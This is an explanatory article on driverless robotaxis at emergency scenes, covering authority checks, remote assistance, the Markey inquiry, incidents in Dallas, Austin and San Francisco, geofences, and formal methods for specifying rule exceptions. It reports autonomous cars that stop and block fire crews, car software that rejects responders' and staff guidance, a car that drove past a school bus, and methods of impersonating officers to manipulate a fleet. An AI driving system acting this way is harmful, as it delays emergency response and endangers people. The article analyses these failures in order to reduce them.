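The car was right to stop, but a wrong answer set it moving again. The same could happen with an officer's order, particularly if the employee sees only the current camera images, where a truck may be blocking the view of the officer. The software could reduce that risk by showing the employee a recording of the officer's last signal and getting a second opinion when the employee's answer contradicts the car's sensors.

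### Mistaken authority and impersonation

Many people who direct traffic without legal authority mean well. A passer-by may step into an intersection after a storm has knocked out the signals, or a security guard in a yellow vest may direct cars outside a stadium. Drivers are often right to cooperate. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. A human driver would first check the other traffic and judge how competent the person seemed. Software that obeys anyone in a yellow vest will sometimes follow a person who hasn't noticed a truck coming.

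Someone could also pretend to be an officer to trap a car with a passenger inside, send it somewhere or film it doing something foolish. People can try this on human drivers too, but a driver can ask for identification or sense that something is wrong. A trick that works on one robotaxi will probably work on the rest of the fleet until the company changes the software, whereas another human driver might not fall for it.

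The best protection is to limit what a gesture alone can make the car do. If waving at a robotaxi can only make it stop, or back up a few metres when the road behind is clear, an impersonator has little to gain. Stopping can still endanger a passenger whom someone is threatening, so the car should also alert an employee who can look through its cameras and speak to the people involved.

### Comparing proofs of authority

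Apart from California's 30-second limit for answering responders, the times in this table are rough estimates.

| Proof | Time needed | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform or insignia | 1–2 seconds | The person probably has authority | Darkness, raincoats and similar clothing |
| Flashing vehicle lights | 1–2 seconds, from far away | An emergency vehicle is present | They don't show who is signalling or what the person wants |
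| Call to the company | Up to 30 seconds for an answer in California, then the conversation | What the responder wants, in words | Busy lines and mistaken employees |
| Signed digital message | A few seconds, once the equipment exists | Who sent the order, where it applies and when it ends | Every agency needs the equipment and has to keep it secure |

None of these is both immediate and hard to fake, so how long the car waits for proof should depend on the order. It needs hardly any proof to stop. A person in uniform beside a vehicle with flashing lights should normally be enough for it to back up a few metres. It should wait for a call or a signed message before driving the wrong way down a highway. The extra minute would cause little delay, because officers need at least that long to clear the road.

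Two weak pieces of evidence can together be fairly strong. If the software wrongly accepts a uniform once in 100 times and wrongly connects a person with a patrol car once in 20, it will make both mistakes together only once in 2,000 times, provided the mistakes are unrelated. On a film set they are related, because the costumes and the prop patrol car would cause both mistakes at once.

A call lets the responder explain what a gesture can't convey. CBS News reports that the officer who moved the Waymo at the Austin shooting appears to have made such a call through the car's external speaker. An employee who takes a call this way can use the car's cameras to see who is speaking. An ordinary phone call is weaker proof of who is speaking, so the employee may need to check a risky order with the police dispatcher, which takes longer.

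To sign a digital order, the agency uses a secret key to compute a signature from the order's text. The car checks the signature with a second, matching key, which need not be secret, and the check fails if anyone has changed the text. The message can name the road, the direction, the exit and when the permission expires. It can also carry a serial number, so that the car ignores a copy sent again later. A signed message would suit an order to drive back to the last exit better than any gesture. But the signature proves only who sent the order, so the check would not detect a dispatcher's mistake, such as entering the wrong ramp.

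An order sent electronically can still be slow to take effect. On the night of the Austin shooting, dispatchers told driverless cars to stay clear of the area, but the restriction didn't take effect for about half an hour, council member Paige Ellis told FOX 7 Austin. She did not explain the delay. A computer can deliver such a message in about a second, but an employee may still have to read it, draw the area on a map and approve the change. Until the restriction took effect, a car arriving at the scene had to rely on what it could detect of the officers and vehicles in front of it.

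## What can people do when the car cannot make the manoeuvre?

When a driverless car cannot back up or turn round by itself, an employee can help remotely or a responder can get in and drive. Dispatchers can also try to keep other driverless cars away. All of these options have limits, and in recorded cases they took minutes.

| What people do | Who acts | How long it has taken | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
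| Remote assistance | A company employee advises the car's software | 5 to 10 minutes to back up a Cruise car in 2023 | The software rejects the advice, or too many cars need help |
| Remote driving | A company employee steers and brakes | Unknown | The connection is slow or drops out |
| Manual takeover | A responder at the scene | Under 3 minutes for the whole episode at the Austin shooting, according to Waymo; about 3.5 in Dallas; 30 at the Interstate 280 fire | The company is slow to hand over control, or the car has no steering wheel |
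| Emergency geofence | A dispatcher and the company | Up to 2 minutes allowed in California, about half an hour in Austin | The car is already inside and has no way out |

### What a remote assistant can command

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He later published their replies, which are the best public description of what these employees do.

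Motional's robotaxis usually still carry a human supervisor. When one meets something unusual, it stops, sends a remote assistant a picture of the scene and proposes a plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get round a blocked pick-up area. The car checks its surroundings again before moving and stays still if it detects something in its path. At an emergency scene, the assistant can also direct the car to move or stop. If that fails, Motional may send someone to the car, according to its letter to Markey.

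May Mobility's assistants can approve a driving choice that takes the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". A car would need approval of this kind to reverse in a traffic lane, although the company gives no examples of such choices. The software can still reject, change or delay what the assistant suggests.

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. This protects people from an assistant who is tired or looking at an old image. But it also means an assistant who tells a firefighter "I'll back it up" cannot be sure the car will do it. In the Atlanta parking lot, a Waymo representative could only tell the passenger that the car was not taking his suggestion.

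The software can also wrongly accept a remote assistant's advice, as it did when a Waymo drove past a school bus in January 2026. Markey's investigators asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence or had received outdated images. The assistant worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff probably wasn't to blame.

A driverless car won't request help with a problem it hasn't detected. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that the assistants at Aurora, a driverless trucking company, respond to requests that the truck sends. If the software hasn't detected that the truck is blocking a fire engine, the responder has to contact the company and tell the assistant what is wrong.

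### Remote driving at walking pace

Of the seven companies, only Tesla said that its staff can drive a car remotely, which it described as a last resort. An employee can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to TechSpot.

That is fast enough to back up for a fire truck but slow for a closed highway, where driving two kilometres back to the last exit would take about seven and a half minutes. Unlike with remote assistance, the employee doesn't have to find a suggestion that the software will accept. But the employee does have to notice any firefighter crouching behind the car on a delayed video feed.

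Suppose the employee takes one second to react, and the images and commands each take 0.15 seconds to travel. A car reversing at 1 metre per second would then need 1.55 metres to stop, by the stopping-distance formula used earlier. If software controlled the car and reacted in 0.3 seconds, the car would need 0.55 metres. Most of the difference comes from the person's reaction time, so a faster network would help only a little. For a short reverse, it may be best to let the employee choose the path while the car can still use its sensors to brake by itself.

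People have fewer options with heavy trucks. Interiano writes that Aurora's design rules out remote driving, partly so that no outsider can take control of a truck. California doesn't require heavy trucks to have an override for responders either. If an Aurora truck gets stuck and advice doesn't help, somebody may have to bring a qualified driver or a tow truck.

### What Markey's investigation found

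Markey published his findings on 31 March 2026. The table draws on the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) and on the companies' letters. The delay is the time information takes to travel one way between the car and the assistant.

| Company | Remote driving? | Where the staff are | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
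| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | United States | Not given |
| Waymo | No | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from US staff, 250 from overseas staff |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 at worst |

Markey's office objected most strongly to Waymo's overseas staff, who make up half of the company's remote assistants and need a local driving licence rather than an American one. It also argued that the differences in delay between companies show that each sets its own safety threshold. It cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

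The figures that Markey's office published are network delays, which matter little to a fire crew waiting behind a stationary car. Replacing Waymo's overseas assistants with American ones would save a tenth of a second in each direction, while responders have waited minutes. Markey's more useful question was how long a car waits before a person starts to help it. Aurora did not give a time. Motional said that it measures how long its staff take to connect and resolve a request, but did not give the results.

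Waymo's overseas staff may also be less involved at emergency scenes than elsewhere. Axios reports that the company has a US-based Event Response Team of its most experienced assistants, who deal with police, collisions and towing. An overseas assistant could still answer a car's first request, before anyone realises that it concerns an emergency.

No company would say how often its assistants step in. May Mobility argued that such figures change quickly, are not comparable between companies and could mislead people. It has a point, because one company may count a single tap on "yes" as an intervention while another does not. But companies could report how often responders contact them and how long each car then takes to move. Those figures would be easier to compare and more informative about emergency scenes than the total number of requests.

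Motional disclosed that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting round unusual stationary obstacles, and that by 2026 the share had fallen to about 6 per cent. The company credits better software, but it gave no totals, so the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common.

In his letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) wrote that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be a useful backup. He asked the agency to investigate the companies and was preparing a bill with rules on where assistants work, their qualifications, network delay and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The listed rules did not include a time limit for moving a blocking car out of the way.

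### When a responder gets in and drives

To take over a Waymo, a responder usually first contacts the company. In recorded cases, people have called the number on the car, scanned a code on it or pressed the support button inside. The responder explains the problem to a company employee, who may ask who is calling before handing over manual control. The responder then gets in and drives the car out of the way.

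A gas explosion and fire at an apartment complex in the Oak Cliff area of Dallas shows how long this can take. Three people died, five were injured and more than 100 firefighters responded. The explosion probably happened on 28 May 2026, because that date is in the file name of a body camera still in DeLatte's report of 4 June.

Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda, one of the first officers there, found an empty Waymo sideways in the road. He shouted at it, then reached in and grabbed the steering wheel. Neither moved the car. Guessing Headlights' *A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo* gives the times from his body camera:

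| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Banda approaches, tries to move the car, presses the support button and waits for an answer | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| He explains the problem and waits for manual control | 2 minutes 8 seconds |
| Total | 3 minutes 30 seconds |

(The first figure is the total minus the second.) Banda waited more than a minute for an answer. If Texas had imposed California's 30-second limit and Waymo had met it, he would have saved 30 to 50 seconds. The longer delay came after an employee answered. Banda said there was a fire round the corner and the car was blocking the road, and the employee replied that the system was experiencing "a minor issue".

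The employee also asked Banda to identify himself, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. Some check is reasonable, because otherwise anyone could press the button and drive off in the car. But the employee could have looked for a uniform through the car's cameras while Banda was talking. The police dispatcher could have confirmed his identity once the car was at the kerb.

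Waymo said that the car was making a three-point turn to leave the area, as other drivers were doing, and was yielding to passing traffic. It also said that traffic could still get past. Cars may have been able to, but Banda was trying to clear the way for fire trucks, which need more room. None of the accounts includes how long any truck had to wait, so the effect on the firefighting is unknown. The car stayed across the road because it was waiting for other vehicles to pass, which is the difficulty with half-finished turns described earlier.

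### Training for a car without a driver

Banda said that he had never dealt with a vehicle nobody was driving and had no idea what to do. Waymo runs hands-on training for local agencies before it opens its service to the public. In December 2025 it added a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association, a body that represents state road safety offices. As GHSA (2025) describes it, the course has three modules:

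- how the cars work, where they operate and how they respond to police and emergency operations;
- how to approach a car and interact with it;
- how to get passengers out and disconnect the battery.

Responders who pass a quiz at the end receive a certificate. A Jalopnik writer who had trained as a first responder criticised an earlier set of slides on the association's website. The writer found the overview decent but thought it lacked the essential part, which is what to do when the car doesn't respond, other than call the number on its side.

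More training would have helped Banda find the right button sooner, but it would not have shortened the two minutes after the employee answered. Training also has to reach everyone who might respond, and a large fire draws crews from many agencies, some from places where no robotaxis operate. A procedure that an untrained officer could follow from a label inside the door would be more dependable than one that relies on a course taken a year earlier.

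### Whose job is it to move the car?

Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department, has objected to how often police and firefighters have to deal with stuck Waymos. Landymore, in Futurism, quotes the complaint that "our first responders should not be AAA roadside assistance". AAA is an American motoring club that helps drivers whose cars have broken down.

Waymo replied that it had added a way to switch its cars to manual driving because responders asked for it. The company said it doesn't intend this to be the usual solution and that its cars will move out of the way by themselves whenever possible, according to Guessing Headlights' *Confused Waymos Keep Getting in the Way of Emergency Responders*.

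Both positions make sense. In 2023 a Waymo representative refused to let a San Francisco firefighter move a car and insisted on waiting for a technician. That was worse than letting the firefighter move it, because a responder already standing beside the car can nearly always move it sooner than someone who has to travel there. So responders should have the option of moving the car themselves.

Carroll objects to how often emergency responders have to move the cars themselves. An officer parking a robotaxi isn't directing traffic or helping an injured person, and the city pays for that time. If police regularly move stuck cars for free, the company also has less reason to hire technicians or improve its software. At the Interstate 280 fire, Waymo relied on public staff to complete the trip, which goes well beyond letting a firefighter move an obstacle.

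If the cost recovery fee proposed in San Francisco covered the time responders spend moving cars, a company would have to compare the fee with the cost of sending its own people.

### Cars without a steering wheel

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a responder cannot get in and drive it away. If its software can't find a way out and Zoox's remote staff can't help it find one, the remaining options are to tow the vehicle or bring in someone with special equipment.

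*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) notes that many slow driverless shuttles have a handheld controller, like one for a video game, for the attendant on board. A robotaxi company could let responders use something similar. It would have to keep the controller in the vehicle, protect it from passengers and teach every agency to use it. Somebody steering from outside the vehicle could also easily lose sight of what is behind it.

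Remote staff therefore matter more for Zoox than for Waymo. Zoox, which calls these staff tacticians, told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". If the car rejects good guidance, a responder can still use the steering wheel in a Waymo, but a Zoox has none and may have to wait for a tow truck, which would struggle to get through a street full of fire engines. Zoox now has federal permission to deploy thousands of vehicles, so responders may soon meet this problem more often.

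### Keeping cars away with an emergency geofence

It is better to keep driverless cars away from the scene with an emergency geofence, an electronic boundary around an area they are to leave or avoid. In California, an emergency official, who can be a dispatcher, sends the company a message describing the area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Typically, its computers would mark the roads inside the boundary as closed on the cars' maps. Cars outside then plan a route round the area, and cars inside look for a way out. The company also has to find new drop-off points for passengers who were going there.

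AB 1777, the state law behind the rule, gives the company two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave the area. Guessing Headlights describes the rule as requiring the cars to vacate the area within that time, but they need additional time to drive out and may have no road to leave by.

Even two minutes is long enough for more cars to arrive, since a car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 1.3 kilometres in that time. Dispatchers could compensate by drawing a larger boundary, but many more cars would then have to leave at once, and some may use the same streets as the arriving fire engines. If 1,000 robotaxis were spread evenly over San Francisco, which covers about 120 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of 500 metres would contain six or seven of them, and one with a radius of a kilometre would contain about 26.

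A geofence is of little use to a car already trapped inside it. If the car has a fire engine in front of it and a queue behind it, its route search finds no lawful way out, with or without the geofence's instruction to leave. Someone has to move the queue, guide the car backwards or drive it.

The message can even make things worse, because a car that receives a geofence near a fire could start the same kind of turn that left the car in Dallas across the road. Waymo says that car was trying to leave the area, though none of the accounts mentions a geofence there. Perhaps cars within a block or two of the scene should pull over where they leave the most room and wait for help, while those farther away drive out.

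### Shutting down a whole city's cars

Goodall considers what would happen if a government used this power over a whole city. He starts with the search for the Boston Marathon bombers in April 2013, when officials asked people in the Boston area to stay indoors. Compliance was voluntary, and 19,000 National Guard troops were deployed. Experts estimated the economic losses at $240 million to $333 million a day.

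A lockdown would be much cheaper to enforce if most cars drove themselves and had no steering wheel. A government could jam the cars' wireless connections, though US law bars state and local authorities from jamming them. It could have map companies mark roads as closed or add a "digital fence" that a car will not cross, whatever its sensors detect. Police could also put out traffic cones and rely on the cars to obey them. In 2023 Waymo and Cruise accounted for 99 per cent of driverless miles in California, so officials there would have needed only two companies to cooperate.

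Goodall's worry is that governments would use lockdowns more often, over larger areas and for longer, because they would be so easy to impose. He proposes guidelines to prevent this:

- Elected leaders should make the decision, since it affects a whole city, rather than leave it to commanders at the scene.
- The area, the duration and the kinds of travel affected should be as small as possible.
- People should still be able to reach medical care, do essential work and look after relatives.
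- The restrictions should end automatically unless officials renew them.

Several of these ideas would also suit a geofence around a single fire. An expiry time is the most obviously useful, because a dispatcher busy with the next emergency may forget to cancel the boundary. The exceptions are harder to apply, because a robotaxi may be taking someone to a hospital inside the area and its software cannot easily determine how urgent the trip is.

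### How remote help runs out

Each remote assistant can look after many cars because the cars rarely need help at the same moment. In March 2026 Waymo told Axios that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. If each assistant helps one car at a time, they can provide at most 1.4 minutes of help per car per hour on average. The real figure is presumably lower, since the assistants can't all be busy all the time.

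Call centres estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall also uses. Let N be the number of assistants. Let A be the average number of requests per hour multiplied by the average length of a request in hours, which gives the number of assistants that the requests would keep busy on average. When A is smaller than N, the chance that a new request has to wait is:

W ÷ (S + W)

Here W = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A), and S is the sum of Aᵏ ÷ k! for every whole number k from 0 to N − 1. With 70 assistants, the formula gives:

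| Assistants needed on average | Chance that a request has to wait |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 60 | 15% |
| 65 | 44% |
| 70 or more | Practically certain, and the queue keeps growing |

When demand rises by 30%, from 50 to 65, requests go from almost never waiting to waiting nearly half the time. The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, which is not true in a power cut or an earthquake, when hundreds of cars run into the same problem within minutes.

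Goodall considered an extreme case in which all driving in the United States was automated. He assumed that each car would need help once every 397 hours, based on how often Waymo's test cars in California disengaged their automated driving in 2018, and that each request would take five minutes. The country would then need 19,072 remote workers, only some of whom would be on duty at any time because they would work in shifts. But if every car on the road in Boston needed a remote driver at once, that city alone would require 147,000.

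### The power cut of December 2025

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city and traffic lights went dark. LexisNexis' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* reports that Waymos stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on and that the company halted its service. More than a thousand Waymos were stranded at some point during the blackout, which lasted about three hours.

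Waymo's staffing figure from the following March was 70 assistants. If 1,000 cars had sent requests for help at once, and all 70 assistants had dropped their work in other cities to respond, each would have had about 14 cars to handle. The last car would have waited about a quarter of an hour at one minute per car, and more than an hour at five minutes per car.

Jalopnik reports that most of the cars moved after a few minutes. Waymo later said people had to retrieve more than 60 by hand, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. If each retrieval took half an hour, as at the Interstate 280 fire, 60 cars would have required 30 hours of work when the city's responders were already busy.

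Carroll said that a 911 operator once waited 53 minutes on Waymo's emergency hotline. WIRED mentions this in its account of the blackout, while Jalopnik presents it as a separate incident. A wait that long would be more worrying on an ordinary day than just after a thousand cars had stopped. Carroll was also concerned that residents were calling 911 to report frozen cars, which can delay calls from people whose lives are in danger.

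Manual takeover was the only alternative that didn't require the assistants to have time to solve each car's problem, but it may still require them to answer a call. In both Austin and Dallas, the officer spoke to the company before driving the car away. If responders always need an employee to release the controls, an overloaded hotline will delay them too. An earthquake that disabled the mobile network could prevent remote assistance, remote driving, geofencing and any takeover that requires a call. Motional and Nuro say their cars come to a safe stop if they lose their connection, which is sensible for one car but much less so if hundreds stop on streets that ambulances need.

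### What has changed since the power cut

Waymo told WIRED that after the blackout it had changed some internal policies and increased its training and contact with responders. Since July 2026, a 53-minute wait would also break California's 30-second limit. To meet that limit in another blackout, a company would need spare staff or a separate line for responders, so that they don't have to wait behind stranded cars and their passengers.

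Waymo's fleet has also grown, reaching 4,488 driverless cars by November 2026. It would need about 105 assistants on duty to keep the ratio of assistants to cars it had in March. Even at that ratio, responders would have more stopped cars to move in a citywide emergency. Waymos blocked San Francisco intersections after the 4 July fireworks, so the measures taken since December had not prevented another mass blockage.

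Hiring enough assistants for the worst night of the year would be expensive, and most of them would have nothing to do on other nights. Companies can instead reduce how often cars need help. A power cut produces far fewer requests if cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop without asking anyone. Cars that can pull over before asking for help also do less harm to everyone else during a long wait. The assistants would then have more time for cars that are blocking a fire engine, provided the company answers those first.

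## How could permission to break a rule be specified?

Engineers who want to let a driverless car back up for a fire engine, or drive the wrong way off a closed highway, must specify when it may do so, how far it may go and what ends the permission. The specification must be exact enough for software to evaluate and for a tester to check whether the car followed it. Short rules such as "obey the officer" and "never drive the wrong way" don't meet that standard.

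### Why "obey the officer" is not enough

Rule 105 of Britain's Highway Code already tells drivers to follow the directions of constables, traffic officers, traffic wardens and school crossing patrols. In *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) developed a way to turn UK road rules into a form programmers can use. They rewrite each rule with the words IF, EXCEPT, THEN and ELSE, then convert it into Boolean logic, in which every condition is either true or false.

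They list Rule 105 but do not convert it. An attempt in their format might look like this:

- IF an authorised person directs the car,
- EXCEPT where following the direction would endanger someone,
- THEN stay still and report the problem,
- ELSE follow the direction.

The car should follow a direction when an authorised person gives it and following it would not endanger anyone. This rule is easy to state but hard to apply. The software has to decide from camera images whether an authorised person is directing the car. It also can't treat danger as simply present or absent, because reversing always carries some. The rule sets no speed, distance or end point either, so an order to back up would permit reversing five metres or five hundred.

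McLachlan and colleagues trace this difficulty to the way traffic law developed. Rules for manufacturers are precise, while rules for drivers use flexible terms, such as "reasonable care", that people must interpret. The researchers also tested three production cars with driver assistance, none of them driverless, against 23 UK rules. The most advanced, a 2020 BMW, could read a fixed stop sign but missed one held by a school crossing patrol. In almost half of the trials it classified the person holding the sign as a small stationary vehicle, an error that would prevent software from assessing whether the person has authority.

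### Why "never drive the wrong way" fails too

A flat ban is easy to program and test, but it forbids some manoeuvres that nearly everyone would want. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo that swerved around a fallen scooter rider and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Most people would excuse the Waymo and have doubts about the Tesla, but a ban treats both alike. At the Interstate 280 grass fire, a ban would have kept the robotaxi where it was after police had turned everyone else round.

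McLachlan and colleagues mention a proposal to make automated cars capable of "strategic rule breaking", but offer no method for deciding when a car should break a rule. Researchers have developed three main ways to specify exceptions to rules: ranked rules, temporal logic and operating modes.

### Ranked rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, described the method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each possible outcome gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule, with zero for full compliance. When the rules form a single ranking, the car compares two outcomes by finding the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ, and chooses the outcome with the lower score on that rule. In the paper's simplest example, a car that cannot stop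 in time crosses a double line to avoid an obstacle, because "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the line".

The same method can handle a firefighter's order to back up. Suppose the ranking is "do not hit anyone", then "follow a responder's order", then "keep to the lane's direction":

| Choice | People hit | Order ignored | Metres against the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0 | 1 | 0 |
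| Back up, nobody behind | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Back up, firefighter behind | 1 | 0 | 5 |

If nobody is behind the car, backing up is better than staying still, because it follows the order and does no worse on the rule against hitting people. If a firefighter is crouching behind the car, it stays still despite the order, because the rule against hitting people has the highest priority.

The ranking has two weaknesses that are hard to see with such small numbers. First, the car would make the same choice if the 5 in the last column were 3,000, because no amount of wrong-way driving can outweigh breaking a higher rule. Second, a real car can only estimate its risk of hitting someone, and that risk is nearly always slightly lower if it stays still. If the top rule scores that risk directly, the car will almost never back up, even for a fire truck.

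Engineers can fix both problems within the method, since a rule may use any scoring function. They can have the top rule count any risk below some threshold as zero, and they can add a distance limit as a separate rule ranked above obedience. But someone still has to choose the threshold and the limit, because the ranking doesn't determine them.

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation, rather than engineers, should set the priorities among rules concerning safety and liability, after public debate. In one of their examples, collisions that are the car's fault rank as worse than collisions that others cause. If police ordered a car to drive the wrong way on a closed highway, any head-on collision would presumably count as the car's fault, unless the rulebook defined fault differently for cars following orders.

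Rulebooks also get large. nuTonomy used about 15 rules for limited driving and estimated that it would need about 200 to cover Massachusetts or Singapore fully. Chang and colleagues work with 19 rules, which allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, so they sort the rules into groups, such as safety, road compliance and progress, and rank the groups. For an ambulance on duty, progress can move above road compliance, which allows it to drive against traffic. A responder's order could trigger a similar change in ranking for a robotaxi, although none of the 19 rules concerns a person directing traffic.

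The researchers compared their ranking with human judgements of pairs of driving paths in 92 scenarios. It agreed with people about 81 per cent of the time, nearly as often as a typical individual agreed with the group's preference (about 84 per cent). But small changes of wording mattered. The original rule required the whole car to be on the correct side of the road. Requiring only the car's centre to be there changed which path the rulebook ranked higher in 69 comparisons. For example, a car halfway through a three-point turn could break the original rule but satisfy the revised one.

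### Temporal logic

Formulas in temporal logic describe what must hold over time, and a computer can check them against a recording of a trip. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, used temporal logic to write traffic rules for dual carriageways and tested them on a public dataset. Versions of temporal logic differ in what they can express. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) uses the operators "always" and "next", and treats traffic rules as mostly about where vehicles are on the map rather than exact measurements. Permission to reverse needs distances in metres and times in seconds, so signal temporal logic, the version that Chang and colleagues use, suits it.

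In that version, G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". A time limit can follow either letter. Three formulas for the manoeuvres in question might be:

1. G (reversing → order in force and nobody within 2 metres behind)
2. G (order in force and road behind clear → F within 10 seconds: reversing)
3. G (driving the wrong way → F within 300 seconds: off the highway)

The arrow in the first formula means that the car may reverse only if the conditions on the right hold. A car that never reverses also satisfies this formula, so the second formula has to require movement. A company that wrote only formulas of the first kind could prove that its cars complied even when they were blocking fire engines.

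The formula permitting wrong-way driving has to refer to something the car can observe, such as a confirmation less than ten seconds old that the road is closed. It cannot simply require that the road be closed, because no recording from the car can show that a ramp two kilometres away was closed. A trip can therefore satisfy the formula and still end in a head-on collision if the confirmation was wrong.

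Chang and colleagues define staying on the correct side using two regions of road, correct and incorrect, both of which can change over time. The company can therefore permit a wrong-way trip in two ways. It can leave the regions unchanged and let a higher-priority rule outweigh the violation, or it can relabel the closed carriageway as correct, so that the trip is not a violation. Relabelling is simpler for the route planner. Still counting the trip as a violation is safer, because a car that starts down the wrong stretch of road will then trigger an alarm.

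The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites a 2023 workshop paper on checking legal compliance with formalised exceptions to traffic rules.

### Operating modes

Engineers can also give the car a separate mode for each exception, with conditions for entering and leaving it. Outside that mode, the planner rejects every path that goes against the lane's direction. The earlier table of states for an officer's stop signal works this way.

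Adding clocks to such a table produces a timed automaton. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes translating Highway Code rules into diagrams of the order of events, and then into timed automata. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) describes the next steps as building software agents that contain these rules and verifying them by model checking, in which a program explores every state a design can reach.

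A small automaton for backing up could have four modes:

| Mode | Leaves when |
|---|---|
| Normal | A responder orders it to back up: go to "checking" |
| Checking | The road behind is clear: go to "reversing". 30 seconds pass: ask a remote employee and return to "normal" |
| Reversing | It has gone 5 metres, or someone comes close: stop and go to "holding" |
| Holding | A responder or remote employee releases it: go to "normal" |

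The Digital Highway Code paper suggests running the automata for several rules together to find conflicts. A car in the "holding" state must stay put until someone releases it. If another rule requires cars to clear a junction within 20 seconds, a car that has backed into a junction and is holding there cannot satisfy both. A model checker would find that case before it happened at a real fire.

Modes are also easier to audit than rankings. False activation means that the car starts a manoeuvre that nobody with authority ordered or that the scene doesn't allow. With modes, this can happen only through one or two known transitions, which testers can concentrate on. But modes work poorly in situations their designers didn't foresee, such as when a firefighter wants the car to back up and then pull in behind a skip. The three methods work best together. Modes can control when an exception is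 available, formulas can set limits while it lasts, and a ranking can settle conflicts between the remaining rules.

### Could an AI model work out the priorities itself?

Large AI models that take in images and text might seem able to resolve such conflicts without a written ranking. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveCombo*, tested 14 of them on multiple-choice questions about simulated driving scenes, drawn from a set of about 70,000 covering the traffic rules of five countries. At the hardest of five levels, one rule requires an action that another forbids. These are the scores of the best model and one of the weakest, in per cent:

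| Level | What the question involves | GPT-5 pro | Llama 3.2 (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One rule | 86.9 | 52.5 |
| 2 | Fixed rules that are compatible, such as signs and speed limits | 83.7 | 49.2 |
| 3 | Compatible rules about other road users | 72.1 | 45.8 |
| 4 | A mixture of both kinds | 69.8 | 41.9 |
| 5 | Rules that conflict | 44.2 | 25.7 |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Thirty human drivers scored above 98 per cent on a sample of 100 questions from each level. GPT-5 pro reached only 47.4 per cent at level 5 when it received written descriptions instead of images, so misreading the images explains little of the gap at that level. Training on the benchmark's own material, combined with other aids, raised one smaller model from 35 to 60 per cent on conflicts. All the models tested are general-purpose, and they date from 2025 except for Llama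 3.2, which dates from 2024. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how newer models or a robotaxi company's own software would perform.

The answer key ranks pedestrian safety first, then making way for emergency vehicles, then "on-site command", and finally traffic lights, signs and road markings. An officer's order therefore overrides a red light, as it should. But read literally, the ranking also requires a car to move for an ambulance when an officer has told it to stay, although the officer may be keeping the space it would move into clear for another crew. Ma and colleagues cite two Chinese traffic regulations for the ranking, which other countries might not share. Even a model that learned the key perfectly would learn only which action to choose, because the key doesn't specify details such as how many metres to reverse.

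### What "When Stopping Fails" proposes

The June 2026 survey *When Stopping Fails*, by researchers at UC San Diego and UC Merced, criticises the minimal risk condition, a driverless car's fallback of stopping. This fallback assumes that a car is less dangerous when it moves less, and that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. The researchers accept this reasoning for a mechanical fault or sensors degraded by bad weather, but it fails when police or firefighters need the space where the car has stopped.

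They support the criticism with a table of 11 incidents, which they classify as failures of perception, planning or control. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In another, several driverless cars in Austin pulled over in severe weather, as designed, but partly blocked traffic and a ramp. The table is headed "AV stopping incidents", but in four of the 11, a car's movement was at least part of the problem, for example when it drove away from police during a stop.

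The authors propose that a car's perception software should send the planning software two confidence estimates with each gesture it recognises, one for the gesture's meaning and one for the person's authority. The planning software would use both to decide whether the order should override normal driving. For spoken instructions, they suggest that the car check whether the action is feasible, lawful and safe before carrying it out. However, a lawfulness check based on the ordinary traffic rules would reject an order such as "back up" that was meant to override them.

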